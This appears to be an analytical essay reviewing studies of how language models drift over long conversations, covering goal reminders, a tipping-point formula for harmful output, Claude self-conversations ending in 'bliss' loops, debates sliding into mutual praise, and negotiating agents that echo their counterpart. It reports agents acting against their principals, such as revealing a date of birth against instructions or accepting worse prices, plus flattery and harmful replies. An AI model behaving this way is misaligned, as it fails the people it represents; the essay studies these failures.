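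The other experiment used τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service dialogues in which an agent with access to a shop's or airline's systems helps a simulated customer. Dongre and colleagues tested three older open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 7B, as the customer. They gave each model a customer's profile and goal, and in some runs restated the goal at turns 4 and 7. In one dialogue, a customer who wanted an economy flight no earlier than 11am revealed their date of birth despite instructions not to. This resembles a buyer's agent giving away private information, although an airline's booking agent has much less to gain from it than a seller would.

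Without reminders, the customers' divergence stayed within a fairly narrow range from early to late turns. With reminders, their average divergence over all turns fell by 7.5% for Llama 8B, 6.5% for Qwen and 11.8% for Llama 70B. The average score from the model judge, OpenAI's o1, rose from 2.84 to 3.30 out of 5 for Llama 8B, from 2.86 to 3.38 for Qwen and from 2.69 to 3.42 for Llama 70B.

These averages suggest that restating the goal helps, but they do not show that drift settles at a new level. Two reminders in a short dialogue could produce the same averages by reducing drift only temporarily, and Dongre and colleagues did see drift resume after some reminders. The judge's scores are also less independent than they look, because its instructions present GPT-4.1's reply as the "ideal reference". A customer who served the goal well but differently from GPT-4.1 could score worse on both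 measures.

The paper also contains a second set of results for reminders, which is hard to reconcile with the first. In the second set, the judge's scores rise with reminders from 4.1 to 4.6 for Llama 8B, from 4.4 to 4.6 for Llama 70B, and from 4.4 to 5.0 for a different Qwen model. The divergence for Llama 8B falls from 0.42 to 0.29, compared with a fall from 5.83 to 5.39 in the first set. The second set may cover only the late turns, but that would hardly explain a fourteenfold difference. Reminders help in both sets, but neither set gives a reliable estimate of how much.

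### What the fitted lines show

The main quantitative evidence for a resting level comes from a set of regressions. Their scale matches that of the rewriting task rather than that of τ-bench. $R^2$ is the share of variation in the changes that the fitted line accounts for.

| Model | Condition | Slope $b$ | Estimated $D^*$ | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no reminders | −0.957 | 1.8 | 0.49 |
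| GPT-4.1 | reminders | −1.250 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no reminders | −1.049 | 14.8 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | reminders | −1.007 | 15.7 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no reminders | −1.432 | 20.4 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | reminders | −2.444 | 17.6 | 0.54 |

Dongre and colleagues read the negative slopes as a restoring force that pulls high divergence back down. But pure noise also gives a negative slope. Suppose that $D_t = \mu + e_t$, where $\mu$ is a constant and each $e_t$ is an independent random number with variance $\sigma^2$. The change is then $e_{t+1} - e_t$. Its covariance with $D_t$ is $-\sigma^2$, so the slope is

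$$b = \frac{-\sigma^2}{\sigma^2} = -1.$$

The change has variance $2\sigma^2$, so the expected $R^2$ is one half. An unusually high value tends to be followed by a lower one because most values are lower, just as a roll of six is usually followed by a smaller roll.

The rows for GPT-4.1 and Llama 70B without reminders match this calculation almost exactly. A slope of −1 could also mean that a real force removes all excess divergence within one turn, but the regression would give the same slope if divergence never carried over from one turn to the next.

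The fits also use very little data. The rank correlations printed with the six fits are all values that seven data points can produce, which suggests that each line is fitted to the seven turn-to-turn changes in one eight-turn series. In samples this small, the estimated slope is biased downwards, so even a random walk will usually give a negative slope, although nothing pulls it back towards a fixed level.

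The effect of reminders on the resting level is also unclear. Dongre and colleagues report a consistent downward shift, and their main example is the fall from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 8B, but the estimate for Llama 70B rises from 14.8 to 15.7. The fitted process for Llama 8B would also not settle at 17.6. With $b = -2.444$, each turn multiplies the gap from the resting level by −1.444, so a divergence 1 above that level would be 1.4 below it one turn later and 2.1 above it the turn after that. The slope estimate is probably just imprecise and the true slope far from −2.4, but in that case the estimate of 17.6 is imprecise too.

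Dongre and colleagues also plot a running average of the divergence, which flattens out. A running average tends to flatten whatever it averages, because each new turn counts for less, with the eighth turn contributing an eighth of the average.

The level of $D_t$ is also difficult to interpret. Llama and GPT-4.1 phrase things differently, so they diverge on the first turn, before any drift could occur. A flat line at 15 may therefore reflect a permanent difference between the two models plus a small amount of drift. The level would also change with a different reference model. Even the figures for GPT-4.1 measured against itself vary, from below 0.05 in the method description to about 0.7 in a plot and 1.8 in the regression.

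I think the data still support a simpler finding, that divergence did not visibly rise over eight or ten turns. This is evidence against rapid, unlimited growth, but slow growth could easily have gone undetected. For Llama 70B without reminders, the typical scatter around the fitted line was 4.3. If divergence grew by 2% a turn from 14.8, it would rise by only about 2.2 over the rewriting task but reach seven times its original size after a hundred turns.

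The finding also does not extend to open-ended chat. The simulated customers had a goal throughout, and the system prompt in the rewriting task told the model to check every constraint before each reply. If having a task keeps divergence steady, these experiments would show steady divergence, but open-ended chat might still drift. The study included no condition without a goal for comparison.

### A tipping point

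Live Science's *Physicists develop early warning system* describes a study that Johnson and Huo published in *Patterns* in October 2026. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), apparently an early version of that study, gives the full formula. The target is whatever the experimenter defines as acceptable content, such as correct statements about the shape of the Earth.

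Johnson and Huo represent content as vectors taken from inside the model. Let $\mathbf{u}$ be the average vector for six acceptable phrases, such as "The Earth is round", and $\mathbf{v}$ the average for six unacceptable ones, such as "The Earth is flat". They reduce the whole network to a single effective attention head, which combines the conversation so far into one vector. The next piece of text is acceptable or unacceptable depending on whether $\mathbf{u}$ or $\mathbf{v}$ has the larger dot product with that vector. The dot product of two vectors is larger when they point in similar directions and when they are longer.

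If the user's question is already closer to $\mathbf{v}$, the bad answer comes immediately. If it is closer to $\mathbf{u}$, an acceptable answer comes first and joins the conversation, pulling the combined vector towards $\mathbf{u}$. This sounds as though it should make the next answer safer. But if $\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}$ is larger than $\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{u}$, a vector closer to $\mathbf{u}$ favours unacceptable content more strongly, and each acceptable piece of text brings the switch nearer. For a conversation with pieces $\mathbf{p}_1, \mathbf{p}_2, \ldots$, the number of acceptable pieces before the switch is

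$$n^* = \frac{\sum_i (\mathbf{p}_i\cdot\mathbf{u} - \mathbf{p}_i\cdot\mathbf{v})\,e^{\mathbf{p}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}/s}}{(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v} - \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{u})\,e^{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{u}/s}},$$

rounded up, or zero if the result is negative. The constant $s$ comes from the scaling inside the attention head. The top of the fraction is the lead that the conversation so far gives to acceptable content, and the bottom is how much of the lead each new acceptable piece uses up. If $\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}$ is smaller than $\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{u}$, acceptable content reinforces itself and a conversation that starts well never tips.

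Johnson and Huo illustrate this with $\mathbf{u} = (0.8, 0)$ and $\mathbf{v} = (0.9, 0.5)$, so that $\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{u} = 0.64$ and $\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v} = 0.72$. A question at $(0.4, -0.3)$ appears twice, with two pieces of other material in between. If the other material lies at $(0.2, 0.2)$, leaning towards $\mathbf{v}$, the formula gives a switch after one acceptable piece. If it lies at $(-0.2, -0.2)$, the formula with $s = 1$ gives a switch after four. So other material in the conversation can hasten or delay the switch.

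A delayed switch requires $\mathbf{v}$ to be longer than $\mathbf{u}$, because no vector of equal length can have a larger dot product with $\mathbf{u}$ than $\mathbf{u}$ has with itself. This requirement is a possible weakness, since transformers normally rescale vectors to similar lengths before computing attention. Johnson and Huo (2026) tested whether the delayed switch still occurs in a complete transformer layer with such rescaling in a longer paper from May, *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*. It occurred in all 50 runs, usually at step 5 instead of step 4. But those layers had hand-set and random weights, so the result shows that the mechanism can exist in a transformer, but not that it governs trained ones.

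### How well the formula predicts

In their February paper, Johnson and Huo tested six models with 124 to 410 million parameters, including GPT-2 from 2019. They asked each model whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people, and used the formula to predict whether bad content would appear immediately or after a delay. The prediction was right in 16 of 18 cases. In May they added a model with 12 billion parameters, which brought the total to 19 of 21, or 18 of 19 without two borderline cases.

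Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026) reports a score of 18 out of 19 for the formula. This is less impressive than it sounds, because most of these models produced bad content at once, and always predicting an immediate switch would have been right in 13 of the original 18 cases. The formula was right in 16. If each prediction had an independent 72% chance of being right, 16 or more of the 18 would be correct about 9% of the time. The score also covers only whether the formula correctly predicted an immediate or a delayed switch, which is much easier than predicting the turn at which a long conversation will go wrong.

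One measure of the models' behaviour uses the same dot-product comparison as the prediction, so some agreement between them is guaranteed. As a separate check, Johnson and Huo had Claude classify 704 generated sentences by meaning, and human readers agreed with its labels. The two measures matched in 16 of 18 cases. Both mismatches involved negation, because a sentence such as "The Earth is not flat" shares most of its words with the claim it negates. The label for bad sentences also covered off-topic or degenerate text, which tiny models not trained as assistants produce constantly, so much of the output that tipped into this category was probably nonsense rather than dangerous advice.

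Johnson and Huo asked a model the same questions, about vaccines, hurting people and self-harm, in two orders. According to Europa Press, the answers were all bad in one order and all acceptable in the other. The formula has no term for order, since it adds up whatever has come before. Order still matters because a bad early answer becomes part of the input for all the later ones.

The evidence that the formula applies to current chatbots is much weaker. Johnson and Huo could not compute the vectors inside commercial systems, so they compared features of their formula with findings by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had tested ChatGPT and other chatbots with high-risk prompts. In one study, for example, the share of harmful replies ranged from 44% for self-harm to 66% for eating disorders. Such differences are consistent with the formula, but also with most other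 explanations.

For longer conversations, the May paper uses a Stanford collection of chat logs from 19 people who had reported psychological harm. Across 207,443 chatbot replies, the strongest predictor of a harmful reply was the share of earlier content that annotators had coded as harmful. Its odds ratio, the factor by which the odds rise with the predictor, was 4.7. The odds ratio for a harmful user message immediately before the reply was 2.7. The length of the conversation so far had almost no effect, with an odds ratio of 1.04 (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.17).

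Johnson and Huo take this as ruling out explanations based on length. It is evidence against the idea that length makes a reply worse regardless of what the text contains. But if long conversations go wrong by accumulating harmful replies, a regression that includes the share of harmful content will attribute most of the effect to that share and little to length. Some conversations may also have been harmful throughout because of their subject, in which case earlier harm would predict later harm even if it didn't cause it.

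They also argue that no competing account predicts the whole pattern. But the account in which a model follows its own earlier replies as precedents seems to predict much the same pattern, without dot products or a tipping point. The regression cannot distinguish between the two accounts because it used annotators' codes and no measurements from inside the chatbots.

### Sudden jumps and smooth averages

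The two models disagree less about the end point than it first appears. For the lean towards unacceptable content, $x$, Johnson and Huo also derive an approximate rule,

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + \lambda x_n(1 - \rho x_n) + \text{noise},$$

where $\lambda$ now stands for the strength of the push and $\rho$ for how soon it runs out. With a moderate $\lambda$ and little noise, a small positive lean grows faster and faster, then slows and settles at $1/\rho$. This process levels off too, at a point where the answers are bad. A stable level of drift is therefore no reassurance until one knows how bad the behaviour is at that level.

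The models disagree about how a conversation gets there, and average curves cannot settle that. Suppose every dialogue has a divergence of 0 until it tips and 20 afterwards. Half have tipped at the start, and half of the remainder tip at each later turn. The average divergence is then 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, the same sequence as in the invented example of gradual drift, although no individual dialogue moves gradually. A researcher would have to check individual dialogues for intermediate values to tell gradual drift from sudden tipping.

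In bargaining, the pattern of drift determines how much a quick deal helps. If each turn closes half the remaining gap to the level where drift settles, seven-eighths of the drift has happened after three turns, so finishing quickly gives little protection. If behaviour instead switches suddenly, a deal that closes before the switch avoids the bad behaviour altogether.

The partner's messages would matter as well. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) describes how a model's acceptable output can push it towards the bad side of the tipping boundary, while text resembling the original prompt pushes it back. In a negotiation, text that restates the buyer's own goal might push the model back in the same way. If bad behaviour means sounding like a seller, the seller's sales talk would push it towards the bad side. Johnson and Huo did not test negotiations, so this is an extrapolation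 from their formula. An experimenter could check it by varying the seller's wording while keeping the offers and the number of turns the same.

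## Experiments in which two models talk with no task

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), released with Claude Opus 4, covers 200 conversations of 30 turns each between two copies of the model with no task. The prompts, such as "You have complete freedom", assigned no role or goal, so drift can be measured only against the model's default assistant behaviour.

### From philosophy to silence

The conversations took a similar course. The two copies exchanged greetings and soon began to discuss consciousness and whether they might have it. Later they thanked each other profusely and talked about cosmic unity, often using Sanskrit words and strings of emoji. Some conversations faded into near-silence, in which a reply might contain only the words "Perfect stillness" or blank space. Anthropic calls this end point the "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

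The best-known figure from these conversations, 90–100%, is the share in which the copies quickly turned to consciousness, self-awareness or the nature of their own existence, which is only the first stage. Anthropic gives no percentage for the spiritual stage, but says that "most" conversations had reached it by 30 turns. Ko and Geiping, among others, mistakenly cite the 90% as the share that went through all the stages. The first stage is hardly drift, since an assistant that meets another AI and has nothing else to discuss might reasonably bring up what it is like to be one. The later stages are much further from how a helpful assistant normally writes.

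Counts of words and emoji also suggest that the early stages were more uniform than the late ones. "Consciousness" appeared in every conversation, about 96 times on average. "Eternal" and "dance" each appeared in at least 99% of conversations, so nearly all of them had some poetic language, but the most widespread emoji appeared in only 65.5%. A single conversation can also skew the averages. The spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, or about 3,000 in total, but 2,725 of those were in one conversation. The other 199 conversations averaged about 1.4 each.

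In the 2025 interview *Claude Finds God*, Bowman and Fish, the two Anthropic researchers who worked on these tests, describe bliss as the default outcome. Sam Bowman had tried to steer some conversations towards another genre known from the internet, in which copies of Claude write prophecies of doom in the style of a computer terminal. He got almost none of it, and the bliss state kept appearing. Prompts that steered towards something else could prevent it, but models left to talk about some subject would reach a natural stopping point, express gratitude for the discussion, and then move into bliss.

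Kyle Fish pointed out that the conversations pass through distinct phases, from philosophy to something manic and then to calm. He found this odd because, if two copies of a model merely amplify a tendency they share, a conversation that starts with the topic of consciousness should become ever more philosophical.

### The same model with something to do

Anthropic also ran automated audits of Claude Opus 4. In an audit, another model posed as a human user and tried to bring out bad behaviour, following one of 207 written instructions. Opus 4 often had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. It still reached the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13% of these conversations. In one of them, it began by laying out a criminal network with cryptocurrency mixing and dead drops, and it ended with lines such as "The gateless gate stands open." (In that case drift from the assigned role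 also took the model away from a harmful plan, so distance from a target is not always bad.)

The two settings ran for different lengths, so a fair comparison needs a chance per turn. If that chance is a constant $h$, and a share $s$ of conversations reach the state within $n$ turns, then

$$h = 1 - (1 - s)^{1/n}.$$

The per-turn rate for the audits is $1 - 0.87^{1/50}$, or about 0.28%. For the free conversations, if "most" means just over half, the rate is $1 - 0.5^{1/30}$, or about 2.3%, which is about eight times as high. The true ratio may be larger, because Fish recalls that basically all of the conversations in one batch ended in something like bliss. A share of 95% would imply a rate of 9.5% per turn.

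Two details could shrink the gap. In the audits, a turn is one message from one party, but Anthropic does not specify whether this is also true of the free conversations. If each copy wrote 30 messages in those conversations, the lower estimate falls from 2.3% to about 1.1%. Most audits also stopped after 32 messages rather than 50. If the 13% refers mainly to these shorter audits, their chance per turn rises to about 0.43%. With both adjustments, the chance per turn is still more than twice as high in the free conversations.

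It is harder to say whether the task explains the difference. In the free conversations, the partner was another copy of Opus 4 with no task. In the audits, the partner was a model with its own objective, and it kept raising matters that Opus 4 had to deal with. The auditor could also rewind the conversation and try a different message, which let it discard unproductive exchanges. However, some of the 207 instructions simply asked the two models to talk freely as AI systems. If the 13% includes those conversations, the share was lower among audits with a real task.

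The assumption of a constant chance is almost certainly wrong too. Bliss comes at the end of a sequence, so the chance must be close to zero in the first few turns and higher later. Anthropic extended some of the audits to 100 turns and reports that this "generally" led to surprising behaviour involving spirituality and gratitude. With a constant chance of 0.28% per turn, only 24% of conversations would reach bliss by turn 100. If "generally" means at least half, the chance over the second fifty turns must average at least 1.1% per turn, about four times that of the first fifty. This is a rough estimate, because the extended audits may have differed from the rest and talk of gratitude is not necessarily bliss.

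A rising chance of drift would fit Bowman's description of what happens after a natural stopping point. While an audit still has something to investigate, each message from the auditor gives the model something specific to answer. Once the subject runs out, the rest of the conversation is effectively free talk, regardless of the system prompt. Agents running a small shop have also slipped into such chats overnight. If so, a task delays drift until its work runs out. But the evidence does not rule out the simpler explanation that the chance rises because the conversation has become long. Separating the two explanations would require audits of equal length in which the task runs out at different points.

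### When the copies can stop

In another version of the free conversations, the copies could end the exchange at any time. They usually did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically had not reached the spiritual stage.

The option to stop clearly lowered the number of conversations that reached bliss, but it may not have changed how the copies behaved before they stopped. Even at a constant 2.3% per turn, only about 15% of conversations would reach bliss within seven turns, and the real share would be smaller because bliss comes late in the sequence. Seven-turn conversations would therefore probably contain very little bliss even without the option to stop. Comparing the seventh turn in the two versions would show whether the option does more than shorten the conversation.

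Fish raises the possibility that the models do not want to enter the bliss state and get there only because the conversation is forced to continue. A more modest explanation, which doesn't assume such preferences, is that conversations normally end with thanks. If the program then requires another reply, the most natural answer to a warm farewell is another warm farewell, and after a dozen of these there is little left to write except symbols and blank space. This explains the gratitude and the silence fairly well, but not why the copies discuss consciousness at the start or why their farewells sound spiritual.

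Bargaining agents, like the copies that could stop, can usually end their conversation. In the hotel negotiations of Shekkizhar and colleagues, either agent can do so with a tool, and both have a reason to once they reach a deal. If much of the late drift in open-ended chat comes from goodbyes that don't end the conversation, a negotiation could avoid that part of the drift without being any better at keeping the agents in their roles.

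### Later versions of Claude

Conversations between newer models end differently from those between older ones. Anthropic compared several generations of Claude in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered to selected partners. Each model had 200 conversations of 30 turns with a copy of itself, after an instruction such as "You may act freely in this open-ended context". Anthropic sorted the conversations by main topic and by how they ended.

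Claude Opus 4.1, the successor to Opus 4, ended 32% of its conversations in the bliss pattern. From the 4.5 generation onwards, no model ended any conversation that way. The 32% is lower than the "most" that Anthropic had reported for Opus 4, but it is for a different model and counts only conversations that ended with long runs of affirmations in capitals, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. A conversation that passed through that stage and ended in blank space would belong to another category. Using 32% in the earlier calculation gives 1.3% per turn, still more than four times the figure for the audits of Opus 4.

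The conversations did not become productive when the bliss disappeared. Exchanges of single emoji ended 66% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's conversations and 57% of Claude Opus 4.6's. Mythos Preview remained coherent more often, but 55% of its conversations ended in circular discussion of why they could not end. In one example, a copy promised to treat the next symbol as the last word and not to answer it, but the exchange of emoji and goodbyes continued because the conversation was set to run for 30 turns.

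These endings support the explanation based on unfinished farewells. Training changed the content of the loop from mantras to emoji to commentary on the loop, but a model that must keep replying after it has nothing left to add still seems to end up in a loop. It is debatable whether the newer endings are drift from the default assistant. A friendly emoji is a sensible reply to a friendly emoji, and remarking that the exchange is pointless is arguably sensible too when the model has no way to end it.

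Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4, but in fewer than 5% of those between copies of Opus 4.6 or of Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's most common topic was uncertainty, at 50%. The drop in talk about consciousness is probably smaller than it looks for this model, because its conversations often opened with questions about what the other copy was experiencing, which other researchers might well have counted as talk about consciousness. Half of the conversations between copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 were mainly about the conversation itself.

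This comparison does not show which change in training removed the bliss state, because the models differ in their pretraining data and in several parts of their fine-tuning. Bowman made the same point about earlier generations.

Anthropic also noticed that some conversations started with a small task the copies had invented, but that this structure faded within a few turns. This suggests that not every task will prevent drift. Nobody outside the conversation will check the outcome of an invented task, and either copy can drop it without consequence. The task is also small, so the copies may finish it. In one conversation, two copies of Mythos Preview spent the middle of the exchange writing a sonnet together, then tried to say goodbye.

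The results may not apply to later models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, lists no section on self-conversations in its table of contents. The same is true of Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 and its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

### Debates that nobody can win

Opposed interests might be enough to stop two models from drifting into mutual appreciation, even without a goal. Ko and Geiping provide some evidence on this by having pairs of mostly small, inexpensive models debate 20 controversial topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty, for 20 turns. Some pairs were copies of one model and others were different models. The system prompt placed both models in "a vibrant online discussion forum" and told each that it intrinsically believed one side's view. Each debate began with a neutral message about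 the topic.

A model judge, GPT-OSS-20B, then scored every message. The averages for the first and last few turns were:

| Trait | Range of the score | First turns | Last turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the previous message | −1 to 1 | 0.279 | 0.688 |
| Positivity | 0 to 1 | 0.156 | 0.479 |
| Negativity | 0 to 1 | 0.311 | 0.128 |
| Rebuttal | 0 to 1 | 0.157 | 0.061 |
| Hedging | 0 to 1 | 0.387 | 0.098 |
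| Appeal to reason (positive) or feeling (negative) | −1 to 1 | 0.411 | −0.188 |

The debaters became friendlier and more certain, and they focused less on evidence. Agreement rose and negativity fell in all six models for which Ko and Geiping report separate scores, and both changes were largest in Qwen 3.5. Purely social messages, such as thanks, increased most in GPT-4o mini, from 1.5% of its argumentative moves at the start to 51% at the end. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ended a debate about school uniforms by repeatedly praising each other's dedication. Flattery, however, increased only in GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5, and decreased in Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 and Nemotron.

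Assigning opposite sides did not prevent the shift when there was nothing to win, but it is less clear that the models failed at anything. Their instructions were to give thoughtful and well-reasoned opinions, with no mention of winning or holding their ground, and a thoughtful person in a friendly forum may well concede some points after 20 messages. Growing agreement counts as drift if the goal was to defend the assigned side, but some of it may be an improvement if the goal was a good forum discussion. The repetitive praise surely is not an improvement. A buyer's agent has clearer instructions, because every concession on price makes its result measurably worse.

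Models could also become friendlier without changing sides. After each turn, Ko and Geiping had the models rate statements about the topic on a scale from 1 to 5. When two different models debated, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards the middle from either side, and a GPT model assigned to oppose a proposal sometimes became more supportive of it. Grok 4.1 kept a strong position throughout, even though its score for agreement with the previous message rose from −0.12 to 0.36. Whether a judge would find drift in Grok therefore depends on whether it looks at tone or stated position.

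Ko and Geiping repeated the debates between copies of the same model, this time with both copies as neutral "discussants", to see how much the opposed roles contributed. They compared the conversations on a map of text embeddings after subtracting the average for each topic. Each model's conversations again ended in a region characteristic of that model, so the regions do not seem to depend on the opposed roles. The comparison is visual, though, and covers only where conversations end. Testing whether opposed roles slow the move towards agreement would require comparing the judge's scores turn by turn for neutral and opposed pairs.

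### How distinct the end points are

Ko and Geiping describe the regions as attractor-like basins and measure their separation with a score. For a model $A$, let $W(A)$ be the average squared distance of its final replies from their own centre, and let $d^2(A,B)$ be the average squared distance between a final reply of $A$ and a final reply of another model $B$. The basin separation score is

$$S(A) = \frac{\min_{B \neq A} d^2(A,B)}{W(A)}.$$

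A score above 1 does not show that a model's region is separate from its nearest neighbour, although the paper treats it as a sign of separation. All eight models in the comparison score between 1.50 and 4.08. The score is the average squared distance between model $A$'s final replies and those of its neighbour $B$, divided by $W(A)$, the average squared distance of $A$'s replies from their centre. The numerator equals $W(A)$ plus the average squared distance of $B$'s replies from $A$'s centre, so the score is always at least 1. If both models have final replies at positions 0 and 2 on a line, the centre is 1 and $W(A)$ is 1. The four squared distances between the sets are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2, so the score is 2 even though the sets coincide exactly.

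A better threshold is therefore 2, which only four of the eight models exceed: Gemini 2.5 Flash (4.08), Qwen 3.5 (2.39), Claude Haiku 4.5 (2.31) and GPT-4o mini (2.05). Only Gemini is far above it. The scores of the other four models are inconclusive, because a low score can result either from overlapping regions or from a tight cluster near the centre of a widely scattered one. The latter may well be the case here, since Gemini's final replies form the tightest cluster and are the nearest neighbours of all the other models.

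The conversations do not clearly settle, either. If different topics led to the same pattern of behaviour, the final replies should be more alike across topics than the opening ones. The spread across topics shrank by 13–40% for three models but grew for the other five, and it more than doubled for Claude Opus 4.5. This comparison is loose because the opening spread is identical for six of the models, which suggests that it measures the shared opening message rather than anything the models wrote. The debates were also still moving away from their original topic at the end. Twenty turns may have been too few to reach a stable state, or the models may have a recognisable manner but no fixed state in which their conversations end.

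The evidence for changes in manner is better. Commentary on the conversation itself grew from 6.5% of Claude Haiku 4.5's argumentative moves in the first turns to 48% in the last. Anthropic's researchers had found the same pattern when two copies of Haiku 4.5 talked freely, so it appears whether or not the models are assigned a side to argue. Claude Opus 4.5, which was limited to ten turns for budget reasons, drifted from argument to replies such as "Stillness shared". These replies resemble the final stage of Opus 4's conversations, although Anthropic found no bliss endings in its own conversations with this generation of models.

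When two different models debated each other, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated a copy of itself (self-play). The effect ranged from 68% for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano to nothing measurable for Grok 4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. One model usually moved more than the other. Measured along the line between the two self-play end points, GPT-4.1 nano moved 67% of the way towards its partner, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved only 27%. The replies also moved away from that line by more than 70% of its length, although much of this is ordinary variation between topics, so a mixed debate does not simply average the two models' behaviour.

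In one debate about phones in schools, Haiku observed that the two models had stopped debating and started solving a problem together, and asked whether they had really tested their consensus. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite praised the observation and began to comment on the conversation in the same way. A copy of Haiku would presumably have done so too, but Gemini otherwise rarely made such comments. An experiment that compares open-ended chat with negotiation should therefore use the same pair of models in both, because a change of partner alone can alter how far and in which direction a model drifts.

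## Experiments on buyer–seller bargaining

Bargaining gives a model a reason to keep its position that Ko and Geiping's debaters lacked, so if a task can keep a model in its role, the effect should appear in bargaining. Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for it in hotel bookings, car sales and supply-chain purchases. They paired 22 customer agents (counting different reasoning settings of the same model separately) with three seller agents, which gave 66 configurations and more than 2,500 conversations. They measured whether agents kept their assigned roles, and counted echoing as the failure.

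In the published hotel prompts, the customer agent has a budget of $150 a night. Under its private scoring rule, it earns a point for each dollar it saves, loses a point for each dollar it overspends, and earns 3 points for a late checkout. The hotel agent earns 0.1 points for each dollar of profit and 10 points for completing a booking. A booking therefore earns it as many points as $100 of profit, so it has good reason to offer a discount if the customer holds out.

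### A customer who sounds like the hotel

In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash played the customer and GPT-4o the hotel. The hotel offered to add a late checkout to Room 103 for $20, which brought the price to $160. The customer replied that it had saved the offer "for you", read back the room details, and asked, "Is there anything else I can assist you with today". The hotel then confirmed the booking at that price.

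The customer's reply was polite and accurate about the room, but it should have come from a hotel clerk. It was also a poor decision under the published scoring rule, because the late checkout gave the customer 3 points and took away 20.

Echoing doesn't always cost the customer money. In a car sale, the dealer asked $35,500 for a Toyota and $500 more for a backup camera. The customer agent, played by Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered as if it were the dealer, offering to "include the backup camera for you" at a total of $35,000. The dealer agreed, which saved the customer $1,000. In another hotel conversation, the customer agent told the hotel, "We look forward to welcoming you", but only after it had booked a room for $140, too late to affect the price.

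Shekkizhar and colleagues don't compare prices with and without echoing, so the study shows how often agents lose their role but not how this affects the prices they get. They point out that a company checking only for completed deals would miss the problem, since 93.2% of all conversations ended in a deal. The judge examined only those conversations, so the study can't show whether echoing affects the chance of a deal.

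### How often it happens, and when

Echoing rates ranged from about 5% to 70%, depending mainly on which model played the customer. The table gives results for five models. Any range shown for the deals covers the three kinds of deal.

| Customer model | Echoing in deals | Average turn of first lapse | Echoing in doctor–patient talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73% | 6.9 | 15–18% (range for Gemini 2.5 models) |
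| GPT-4o | 17–58% | 7.6 | none found |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% | about 3 or 4 | none found |
| GPT-5 | 2–10% | about 3 or 4 | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% on average | not given | 30% |

Reasoning before each reply made little difference. The average rate was 37.7% without reasoning and 32.8% with it, and low, medium and high reasoning effort gave almost identical results. In their written reasoning, the models rarely checked whether a message suited their role. The averages are a poor guide to any particular model because the models differed widely. All the models date from 2024 or 2025.

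The rates also depend on the judge. GPT-4o, the main judge, found echoing in 28.0% of a sample of conversations, while three other judges found it in 38–46% of the same sample. Shekkizhar and colleagues infer that their rates may be too low. But human reviewers rejected about 13% of GPT-4o's positive verdicts, so the other judges may have produced more false positives. The ranking of models is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

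The first lapse came at turn 7.6 on average (median 8). A turn is one agent's complete move, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the count includes both agents' moves. Conversations with echoing lasted 9.6 turns on average. If the risk had been the same at every turn, the first lapse in conversations of that length would have come at about turn 5 on average, so the risk must have risen as the negotiation went on.

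Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that attention to the role fades. I think another good explanation is that the end of a negotiation calls for different language from the beginning. Somebody has to confirm the details, say thank you and offer further help, and chat models have been trained extensively to write such messages as the assistant. Both hotel lapses described above came at this stage. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by lengthening some negotiations without bringing them closer to a deal, for example by adding more rooms to discuss.

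A deal that closes after four turns should avoid most lapses if they depend on the number of turns, but closing quickly only makes them happen sooner if they depend on reaching the confirmation stage. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 rarely lapsed, but their early lapses show that a handful of turns can be enough.

A rate of 32.8% over about nine turns corresponds to an average risk of about 4% a turn, slightly above the 3% in the earlier invented example, so bargaining was not especially safe per turn either. The study had no open-ended condition, so it cannot show whether the same models would have drifted faster or slower in free chat. It also capped conversations at about 12 turns per agent, so it provides little evidence about longer negotiations.

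### Imitation or a return to the assistant

A hotel clerk talks much like a default assistant, so a customer agent that starts to sound like the clerk may be falling back on the role it learned in training. The word "echoing" implies instead that the agent is copying its partner.

Some evidence favours this explanation. Customer agents echoed more than seller agents did in all three kinds of deal, whereas simple imitation should also lead sellers to talk like customers. The comparison is imperfect because the study tested many more models as customers than as sellers. In its written reasoning, one customer agent also referred to a "user" who wouldn't care about its score, then planned a polite goodbye. It seems to have treated the hotel as someone it was there to serve.

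In one supply-chain conversation, the seller couldn't find the requested battery cells in its catalogue and offered general guidance. The customer agent, o3 with high reasoning effort, then wrote the seller's proposal itself, offering 100,000 cells at $3.20 each with delivery in 25 days. Copying doesn't easily explain this, because the seller's message contained no such proposal. The agent seems to have filled the gap in the conversation with the most helpful message it could write, even though writing it was the seller's job.

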